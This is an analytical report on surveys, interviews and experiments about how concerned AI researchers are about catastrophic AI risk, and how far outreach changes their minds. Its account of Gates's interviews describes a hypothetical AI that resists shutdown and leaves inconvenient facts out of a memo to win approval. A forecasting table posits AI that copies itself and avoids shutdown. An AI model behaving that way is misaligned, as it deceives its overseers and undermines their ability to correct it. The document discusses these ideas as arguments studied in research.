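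As precautions in its 2023 survey, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", sent many reminders, and paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly that share at most work on AI safety professionally. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had done their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate should have reduced the survey's overall estimate.

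People like Dietterich, who refuse the survey because of their views, are harder to allow for because the survey can't record those views. The *FAQ* mentions a tiny informal poll in which something like 10% of non-respondents might be avoiding the survey for reasons connected with their opinions. Grace considers that unlikely, but suppose it is true and all of these people would have put the chance of extinction at zero. In 2023 they would have made up about 8.5% of everyone contacted. Adding them leaves the median at 5%, because by her account even the answer at the 45th percentile was 5%. In 2024 they would have made up about 9%, and adding them cuts the share who gave at least 10% from 51% to roughly 46%. The median then falls back below 10%, so the newer and more quotable finding doesn't survive a moderate amount of this kind of bias.

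UCL's survey is more exposed. It offered no payment, and its authors expect some self-selection. The size of the problem has itself caused confusion, because the UCL paper gives a response rate of 7.6% and Grace gives 4% for the same survey. Both figures are correct, but they count different things:

| Stage of UCL's survey | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
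| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Grace compares UCL's 4% with ESPAI's 15% in 2023, which favours her own survey because the 15% includes everyone who entered any response. A fairer comparison is between the 14% who reached ESPAI's last question and the 5.3% who completed UCL's survey, and ESPAI still did more than twice as well. Its lead was smaller in 2024, when the 1,580 people analysed were 8% of the 19,874 addresses on its list. Grace also criticises UCL for excluding 20% of its completed surveys. Her own 2024 round excluded 23% of its responses, though for the good reason that they came from people invited by mistake.

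A higher response rate makes bias less likely without ruling it out, and well under half of the population responded to either survey. Still, non-response seems unlikely to explain the contrast between them. For it to be the main explanation, many worried researchers would have had to answer ESPAI and ignore UCL, and ESPAI's invitation gave them little reason to do so. The difference between the questions is a much simpler explanation.

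Both surveys probably tell us least about researchers at the leading AI companies, who matter most to anyone hoping to slow the most advanced systems. ESPAI suggests that its 2024 sample underrepresents them, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Those who worked in firms were more likely than the rest to think that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, but that may not be true of researchers at the leading companies, which are not much like, for example, a firm that applies machine learning to insurance claims.

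### Newer and smaller polls

All of these answers date from 2024 or earlier, before a run of widely reported AI incidents in 2026. The newer evidence is thin. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. If it is the same poll, more than a tenth wanted development to stop altogether.

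The poll also asked about AI systems that improve themselves. About 30% of respondents found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These answers don't necessarily show more concern than ESPAI found, because a person can consider something somewhat plausible and still give it a 2% chance. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% (ten people) expected an extremely negative effect.

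Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the 40% could easily have been 30% or 50%. That range includes the 34% who preferred a slower pace in ESPAI's 2024 round, which also asked a different question. The poll is therefore consistent with anything from no rise in support for slowing down since 2024 to a large one. Being newer is not enough reason to prefer it to ESPAI.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares the views of AI practitioners and the public. It appeared in November 2026 but uses answers collected in 2025. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. After they removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, 76 remained, mostly in Europe. The clearest results concern other subjects, such as copyright, where 31% of practitioners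 and 4% of the public would let companies train models on copyrighted material without consent. The sample can show that practitioners and the public differ sharply on some questions, but it is too small and haphazard to estimate how many of the world's researchers are concerned about safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a larger and more regular survey. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers answers from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This is a far lower bar than extinction, and the panel mixes AI scientists with economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Still, the result suggests that people who follow AI closely now commonly expect serious harm of some kind, so an outreach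 conversation that starts with that expectation may meet little resistance.

### Why the yearly figures do not show people changing their minds

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors to each ESPAI survey, so most of the people who answered in 2024 had not answered in 2023. The average level of concern can therefore rise without any individual researcher becoming more worried.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of established authors give extinction at least a 10% chance and never change their minds. A year later, a third of the authors on the list are newcomers, and 63% of them give at least 10%. The overall figure is now 51%. This would be reported as researchers growing more concerned, though the only change was in who was publishing. Machine learning has many students and has grown quickly, so such turnover could be large. If newcomers are more concerned because they heard about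 AI risk before they entered the field, they also don't count as people converted by outreach to researchers.

Researchers' views can also change without moving the median. It stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023, while people in AI safety wrote, taught and argued a great deal. They may have persuaded nobody, or they may have persuaded many people whose effect on the median was offset by thousands of unconcerned newcomers to the field. The survey would also have missed some converts who changed their work, because a researcher who leaves for a small safety organisation or a policy job may stop publishing at the leading conferences and so drop off AI Impacts' list.

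AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six in 2023, and the response rate fell from 21% in the first round to 10% in the fourth. If the people most eager to answer are also the most worried, a falling response rate could raise the median without any change in opinion. The *FAQ* provides evidence against this for the earlier rounds, since the response rate was higher in 2016 but the median was the same as in 2023. Nobody has published a similar check on the jump in 2024.

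*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a fresh sample of researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But when people who had answered in 2016 were asked again, their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it would be rash to conclude that researchers had become more sceptical. Still, comparing only the fresh samples would have missed this possible shift.

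A similar follow-up on extinction risk could be small. AI Impacts could ask several hundred of its 2023 respondents the same question again, and ask whether anyone had talked to them about AI safety since. If those who had said 1% now said 10%, and most of them had heard the case from somebody, that would be evidence that people had been won over. If they still said 1%, the rise in 2024 came from other people, and outreach should get little credit for it.

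## Interviews: what researchers say when the case is put to them

To find out how many researchers can be persuaded, someone has to make the case to them and see how they respond. Surveys only record what they think beforehand. In the largest attempt, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out. Gates was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and later founded Arkose, an organisation that does outreach to researchers.

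### The Gates interviews

According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came from recommendations. The invitation offered money for a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes about how researchers see AI and the future of the field. It didn't mention AI safety, so people who care about the subject had no special reason to reply. Gates recalled a response rate that was usually below 5%, which would mean at least 1,800 invitations for 92 interviews, and thought the people who replied tended to be friendly and sociable, and to have time to spare or want the money. Such people may be easier to persuade in general than their colleagues.

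The interviews began with general questions before turning to catastrophic risk. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), the first of four sets of questions is about what Duvenaud works on and how he came to it. Gates also asked interviewees about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world would look like in fifty years. Gates then introduced the first step of the case, noting that GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, could already do some translation, coding and mathematics. Gates asked whether more money, better algorithms and better hardware would eventually produce AI that could do any human job, including a chief executive's, and if so, when.

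The second step was the alignment problem. Suppose you tell the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to translate wishes like these into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates asked what interviewees thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will therefore fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

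The third was instrumental incentives, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In Gates's example, an AI has to send humans a one-page memo to get its plans approved. Even if nobody has given it a survival instinct, it may leave inconvenient facts out of the memo to improve its chances of approval.

Gates and two colleagues later sorted the answers into categories. They counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as accepting it, even if that person rejected it at another point. Eighteen people did both with the alignment argument. One colleague did most of the sorting, and Gates didn't check all of it.

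| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% |
| Said that advanced AI would arrive eventually | 73 of 97 (75%) |
| Accepted the alignment argument | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| Accepted the instrumental incentives argument | 55 of 91 (60%) |
| Said they had changed their mind about something | 24 of 58 (41%) |
| Were potentially interested in working on alignment | 13 of 55 (24%) |
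| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, 5–6 months later | 42 of 82 (51%) |
| Reported a new action at work, 5–6 months later | 12 of 82 (15%) |

People debating strategy in 2022 disagreed about whether researchers had already heard the case for concern. Most of these interviewees had not, or at least didn't recognise the word "alignment". Of the roughly 57 who had never heard of it, 30 accepted the argument when Gates explained it. Nearly two-thirds of those who had heard of it accepted the argument, so researchers who knew of alignment had not usually considered the case and rejected it. The gap between the two groups may exist only because sympathetic people are more likely to read about alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by Severin Field that drew on these interviews, also found the least concern among those who knew least about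 AI safety.

In early 2022, many researchers who were new to the argument would accept it within an hour. This was some way short of conversion, because a system can be dangerous without being catastrophic, and eleven interviewees volunteered that advanced AI seemed less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Gates also didn't record who was already concerned about safety, so nobody can calculate a conversion rate from these figures. The question about changing one's mind covered anything in the conversation, and Gates tended not to ask it of people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. If everyone who wasn't asked would have said no, the share who changed their minds falls from 41% to 25%.

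### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask permission to publish their transcripts. The email included two yes-or-no questions about whether the interview had lastingly changed their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Nearly all of them replied, a high response rate for people recruited by cold email.

The 51% who reported a lasting effect could have been affected in either direction. People who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect less often (45%) than everyone else (about 60%). Some of the others may have later accepted the argument, but they may equally have found the conversation memorable and remained unconvinced, or thought of better objections.

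Politeness could also have inflated the answers, since the email came from the person who had paid the researchers and listened to them for most of an hour. But 40 people told Gates that the interview had no lasting effect on their beliefs, and 70 that it had led to no new action, so many were willing to give a disappointing answer. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. If Gates had interviewed another hundred researchers about, say, peer review, some of them would also have reported lasting effects, and only the difference between the two groups would have measured the effect of the case for AI risk.

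None of the twelve people who reported new actions were among the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research. Each had either said no to it or hadn't been asked by Gates, and almost all of them had never heard of alignment before the interview. This may be a fluke. Eleven of the 13 answered the email, and if each had had the same 15% chance of reporting an action as everybody else, there was about a one in six chance that none of them would. Still, the result doesn't support the natural assumption that the people who sound keen in a conversation are the ones who will act.

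### Who shows interest

Gates then spent more than 40 hours looking for traits that predict a researcher's response. If a few traits predicted who was receptive, organisers could target those researchers.

The clearest pattern was that people who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and had published more influential work on average. This doesn't fit the idea that the field's best researchers have considered the case and dismissed it. But the correlation is modest and based on 67 people, and Gates compared many traits without correcting for the fact that some would correlate with acceptance by chance.

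Research area also mattered, though Gates called that part of the data chaotic and advised against trusting it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, and in statistical inference were more sympathetic than those in computer vision and optimisation, and Gates planned to approach fewer people from the latter two fields. Still, in every area with at least six interviewees, a third or more accepted the alignment argument and at least half accepted the instrumental incentives argument. Age and working in industry made little difference in the interviews, whereas in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, people early in their careers and people in industry were more worried.

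Nobody who ruled out advanced AI ever arriving expressed interest in alignment research, while 22% of those who expected it were interested or already working on it. Three-quarters of the interviewees expected it, so those who did are a large and varied group. Neither a person's forecast nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether they told Gates at the time that they had changed their mind, which an organiser can't know before the conversation.

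The receptive group therefore looks broad, at least among people willing to be interviewed, and organisers can't target it well enough to win over all the easily persuaded researchers quickly.

Fewer researchers were willing to work on alignment, and their willingness depended partly on what Gates could offer. Almost all of the 13 who were interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates came to think that interviewees were answering a narrower question, whether their job left them free to take on an alignment project related to their existing work. A vision researcher who says no after hearing only a philosophical argument might say yes to a well-defined problem about vision models. If so, the number of researchers who can easily be persuaded to work on alignment depends on how many such problems people in AI safety can supply.

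### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn's experience supports the same conclusion. Over several years as a master's and doctoral student in Tübingen, he discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, in chats, talks and poster sessions. He reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) that most were more open than he had expected, and that the conversations were much easier than three years earlier.

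He offers several explanations for the change. He may have got better at explaining, gained credibility by starting a doctorate, or lowered his standards. He also points to changes in the field: respected academics had begun to work on the problem, people in AI safety had learned to describe it more rigorously, and AI had become good enough for listeners to imagine what might go wrong. He can't tell how much each of these mattered, and he wasn't talking to the same people each year. But if the easiest people to persuade had been running out in his circles, he would have expected the conversations to get harder, unless the other changes more than made up for it.

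Researchers took Hobbhahn less seriously when he opened with extinction. Some suspected that he wanted attention or was using an enormous imagined harm to make up for a tiny probability. He compares this with his own reaction to claims that nuclear power stations will end civilisation, which he doubts because he can't see the mechanism. Researchers were more interested when he started with a technical problem, such as how little anyone can tell about why a neural network does what it does. He also did better when he explained why some people worry than when he tried to win the listener over. One reader, who had discussed the subject with 30 to 50 academics, suggested also adapting the case to the listener's politics, by raising job losses and the concentration of power with people on the left and censorship with libertarians. None of this comes from a controlled comparison, and Hobbhahn's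 technical opening could attract people who like the puzzle but never come to believe in the danger.

Hobbhahn found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive, and postdocs and professors the quickest to dismiss the problem. In Gates's data, however, those who rejected the arguments were if anything a little younger. Hobbhahn bases his remark about senior people on a handful of conversations and warns against relying on it. A professor may also react differently to a student at a poster than to a Stanford postdoc who has booked an hour of their time.

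The two accounts agree about whether researchers changed their work. Hobbhahn's listeners often asked how they could contribute, but many wanted to describe their existing project as safety research without changing it much. Even those who thought the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did, because doctoral students need publications and safety research looked like a risky way to get them. He knows of people who entered the field because of conversations with him, but he doesn't say how many.

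### Interviews after ChatGPT

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Twenty named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

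These proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people because they worked at leading AI companies, had published on related topics, or other participants and contacts had recommended them. Ten of the 25 came through such personal networks, including those of a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study. The interviewers were collecting opinions, not trying to persuade anyone.

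Everyone interviewed at the leading companies had thought about these scenarios, and they described regular discussions that their managers encouraged. The academics had often given the scenarios little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Another said that an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

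So by 2025 researchers at these companies had probably already heard at work nearly everything they could learn from outreach. Those who remained unconcerned had reached that view among colleagues who discuss the danger openly, so they should be harder to persuade than the people Gates met in 2022. Universities sound more like Granovetter's stalled crowd, and an academic who privately finds the case plausible may need a respected colleague to speak first more than they need another explanation. Some interviewees at the companies also attributed the divide to believers leaving universities to join them, which would leave the academic pool more sceptical. Sceptics replied that companies answerable to investors have a motive to exaggerate what their systems will do.

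### The objections, and what could answer them

Some of the objections Gates heard in 2022 have since weakened without any help from outreach. The most common reason interviewees gave for thinking advanced AI would never arrive was that current progress didn't seem to lead there. One pointed out that any curve that later levels off looks exponential at the start. Information helped a little, since some interviewees didn't know what existing systems could do, and 9 of the 30 who at some point said "never" also gave an estimate of when it might happen. Events have probably helped more. Only about a third of the 2022 interviewees who expected advanced AI thought it might come within fifty years, while AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance of something similar by 2042. By 2025, several of the people Field and colleagues met were planning around measurements of how long a task AI systems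 can complete on their own.

Even so, a core of doubters may remain. About 22% of Gates's interviewees thought that advanced AI would never come, and in UCL's survey two years later, 24% disagreed that it was inevitable. The two questions differ, but progress seems to have changed when believers expect advanced AI more than it has persuaded doubters that it will come.

The second group of objections is that people will stay in control. Interviewees said that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, test systems before releasing them, avoid giving them goals that reward resistance, and have people or other AI systems monitor them. Many non-specialists put this as "we can always switch it off". Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding that a conversation can clear up. Somebody who thinks an AI would resist only if it had a built-in survival instinct has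 missed the point of the memo example. But a well-informed person can also reject the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines its leading defences and concludes that none shows the tendency to seek power to be strong enough to support the fear that AI would disempower humanity. The objection therefore doesn't always come from ignorance, and some people who raise it will know the literature better than the outreach worker does.

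Real cases could persuade people who haven't been moved by either side's philosophical arguments. Some researchers who declined to work on alignment told Gates that they would first need to see alignment problems in existing systems. The widely reported AI incidents of 2026 may qualify, so researchers who asked for examples in 2022 are worth approaching again. However, someone who expects developers to learn from their mistakes could see an incident that developers contained as evidence for that view.

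Many interviewees assumed that the companies, the government or society at large were already dealing with the problem or soon would be. Gates recommended telling them how small and poorly funded the safety community was compared with the groups building AI. That answer was easy to give in 2022, but it may work less well now, because an academic who hears that company researchers discuss these dangers every week has a better reason to leave the problem to them.

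The objection that other problems come first is the hardest to classify, because it rests on a factual belief for some people and on values for others. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said, without being asked, that they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals, and Hobbhahn heard the same view constantly. Some believed that AI is just a tool that does what its user wants. Hobbhahn found that after some discussion these people usually agreed that unintended harm was less far-fetched than it had sounded. Others can grant this and still think that harm to people now has a stronger claim on their time than a possible catastrophe later. That view has prominent defenders, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites one of them, Nick Clegg, as saying while he was Meta's president of global affairs that AI's current problems deserve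 our full attention.

Progress since 2022 hasn't clearly weakened this objection and may have strengthened it, because more capable systems are also more useful to fraudsters and propagandists, which gives researchers more present harms to worry about. If outreach can offer these researchers anything, it is probably work that serves both concerns, such as finding out why a model behaves as it does. They could take up that work without changing their minds about what matters most.

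## Experiments: whether reading or debate changes minds

Gates's interviews had no comparison group. An experiment can create one by giving some people the case for AI risk and the rest something unrelated. Severin Field tried this with AI researchers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, at the end of a survey of what they knew about AI safety and what they believed.

### What researchers know about AI safety

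Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Just under a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. The consent form mentioned AI safety, so anyone who found the subject silly could decline to take part.

Participants rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-step scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Almost everyone knew the two easiest, machine learning algorithms and logistic regression. The table gives the share of participants who had never heard of each of the other six terms or had only heard the name.

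| Term | Rough meaning | Everyone | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI pursue the goals people intend | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
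| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make as few errors as possible on the data available | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend on which | 41% | 44% |

The share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well was 21%, and another 16% knew a little about it. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

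Most of Gates's interviewees in 2022 had never heard of AI alignment, but in Field's later sample only a third knew nothing beyond the name. The safety researchers in Field's sample don't account for the difference, because the academics were slightly more familiar with alignment than the sample as a whole. People curious about safety may have been more likely to answer Field, but the term has probably also spread. If so, fewer researchers now first hear of the problem when somebody from AI safety approaches them.

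A researcher can also know an idea without knowing what people in AI safety call it. Four in ten participants barely knew Markov random fields, a standard textbook topic in their field. And 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If the same people answered this question and the one about knowing the term, at least 14% of them accepted something like the idea without knowing the term.

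In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. In addition, 42% said that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. The 77% therefore includes many people who think somebody should monitor the problem but don't think it is pressing, which makes the result less encouraging for outreach than it looks.

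### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

The participants who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, so Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. If so, outreach could persuade many sceptics just by explaining the subject.

The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. As with Gates's interviewees, causation could also run the other way, with people who are already worried reading more about the subject. So teaching the vocabulary to someone who thinks the idea is science fiction might not change their mind.

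The safety researchers in the sample may alone account for most of the correlation. There seem to have been seven of them, since their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If all seven know instrumental convergence well, and familiarity is unrelated to concern among everyone else, I roughly calculate that the correlation for the whole sample would still be around −0.2.

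Another of the paper's comparisons has the same weakness. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41% of the others. The first group had only about 20 members, so 15% is about three people. The seven safety researchers' average on this statement was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were in the group, about three of the other 13 members agreed, or 23%. With only 13 people, the difference from 41% could easily be chance.

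Other studies don't show the pattern either. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk estimate as respondents overall. Unfamiliarity may still explain why some people are sceptical, but Field's correlation is poor evidence that it explains much of the scepticism among AI researchers.

### Five minutes of reading

The experiment tests the idea more directly, because it gives people some of the information they lack. Each participant rated nine statements about AI risk, spent up to five minutes reading one of four excerpts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again.

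Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the alignment problem in *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is a well-known warning about technology that deals mostly with dangers other than AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth excerpt, which served as the control, came from a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI and didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

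Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the increase was too small for Field to rule out chance. The four excerpts had similar effects, though participants rated Russell's the most convincing. Some criticized their excerpt for extrapolating naively from a graph.

The study could have missed a useful effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per excerpt, so a comparison between one excerpt and the control has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. For the statement that the risks are overstated, that is a full point on the five-point scale. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.7 of a point if answers before and after correlate at 0.7, which is a guess. That is equivalent to seven readers in ten moving a whole step, for example from "agree" to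 "neutral", while the control group stays where it was.

Few people would expect a large effect from five minutes of reading. An excerpt that moved one reader in five by one step, such as from "agree" to "neutral", would be a remarkable success for something that costs almost nothing to send, though it wouldn't mean those readers had been won over. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 280 people per excerpt.

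Comparing answers before and after, without the control, is a more sensitive test. With the same guess about the correlation, it would probably have detected an average shift of about 0.3 points among the 65 or so people who read one of the three warnings. So the warnings probably didn't change many minds, though they may have changed a few.

Field suggests that participants changed their views so little because they have robust worldviews and may be defensive. This fits badly with the explanation that sceptics are unfamiliar with the subject, which implies that informing them should change their minds. But a five-minute excerpt may be too short to make anyone familiar with a subject, and the experiment was too small to support either explanation. It also ended as soon as participants finished reading, so it couldn't detect anyone who changed their mind after thinking about the excerpt for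 a month.

### Readings that researchers like

Perhaps the excerpts were the wrong ones. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a pilot study, run with Collin Burns, that asked 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Participants were paid, and the set took about three and a half hours to get through.

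The researchers ranked Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* first, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews with researchers, Sam Bowman's essay on why more language researchers should engage with safety, John Schulman's post on common arguments about alignment, and Russell's essay. The bottom three were Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research, Ajeya Cotra's account of why alignment could be hard, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and other AI researchers' views, and complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear.

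The exact order means little. The top two had average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4, and a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Everybody went through the items in the same order, so Carlsmith's talk may have scored lower because it came after Steinhardt's posts. It matters more that the bottom three are popular in the effective altruism community, to which many people in AI safety belong. If those people had been sending researchers their own favourite essays, some of the researchers who seemed impossible to persuade in 2022 may have been open to a different one.

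But the study measured whether researchers liked each item, and they may have liked some items because they contained little to dispute. Commenters on the LessWrong version pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never explicitly claim that AI threatens human existence. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. On this view, the problem is the content, and a better presentation would please researchers without changing their minds.

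Gates's talk counts somewhat against that view, because it deals with alignment and catastrophic risk throughout and still came second. It may have done well because it reports what other machine-learning researchers think, which participants said they wanted to know. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, although Gates thought they seemed happy to criticise. Another reader proposed showing people the texts with the authors' names swapped, to see how much of the complaint about "speculative" writing is about who wrote it. Gates doubted there would be the time, money or access to researchers to try it.

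### Eight weeks of argument

Much longer exposure can also fail to change minds. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't to work out together why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents agree to represent each other's views fairly and to look for evidence that would settle the matter. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

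The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for a question on which their disagreement depended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

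They were forecasting the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, so the small movement came mostly from people outreach had already persuaded. The debate had little to do with these six changes. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out, and only one mentioned learning something about how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

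Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side had used. They also agreed about much of the future. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

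Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, also noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines, and wondered whether personality explains some of the difference, in which case better arguments won't remove all of it.

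These results are limited evidence about machine-learning researchers. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and only two were specialists in a relevant field. The organisers had also chosen all 11 because, in a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, they still gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. This excluded anyone those arguments had won over, and 80 more hours didn't move the sceptics much. A researcher who has never heard the arguments might respond quite differently.

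### What would move the sceptics

Participants also said how their forecasts would change if specific events happened by 2030. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if each event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 23% |
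| Experts expect technology that could cause human extinction | 0.75% | 0.19% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32% |

A demonstration of dangerous capabilities would multiply the typical sceptic's risk estimate by ten, whereas theoretical arguments had barely changed it. The researchers Gates met also asked for real examples, so this preference probably isn't limited to superforecasters. But the sceptics gave such a demonstration only a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and would still have been far less worried than the concerned group if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning the answer to one of the best questions anyone found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

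Arithmetic explains some of this. If you put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, you can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that evidence will raise your estimate above 1%, because your possible future estimates have to average out to your present one. So people who are confident that something won't happen must also be confident that they won't change their minds, though they can still be wrong about both.

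The answers about other people's views are relevant to the threshold models. Sceptics said they would become much more worried if superforecasters did, and concerned participants said they would become much less worried if alignment researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind among people you trust suggests they have learned something, though it could also be conformity. In either case, a respected colleague who becomes concerned might persuade a sceptic whom hours of argument had not. But these are predictions about hypothetical events, and people aren't always right about what would change their minds.

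Some of the sceptics were also concerned about AI risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance to AI killing at least that many people within a five-year period before 2100. Some of these people would therefore count as safety-concerned under this report's definition, even though eight weeks of debate barely changed the main forecast.

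### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

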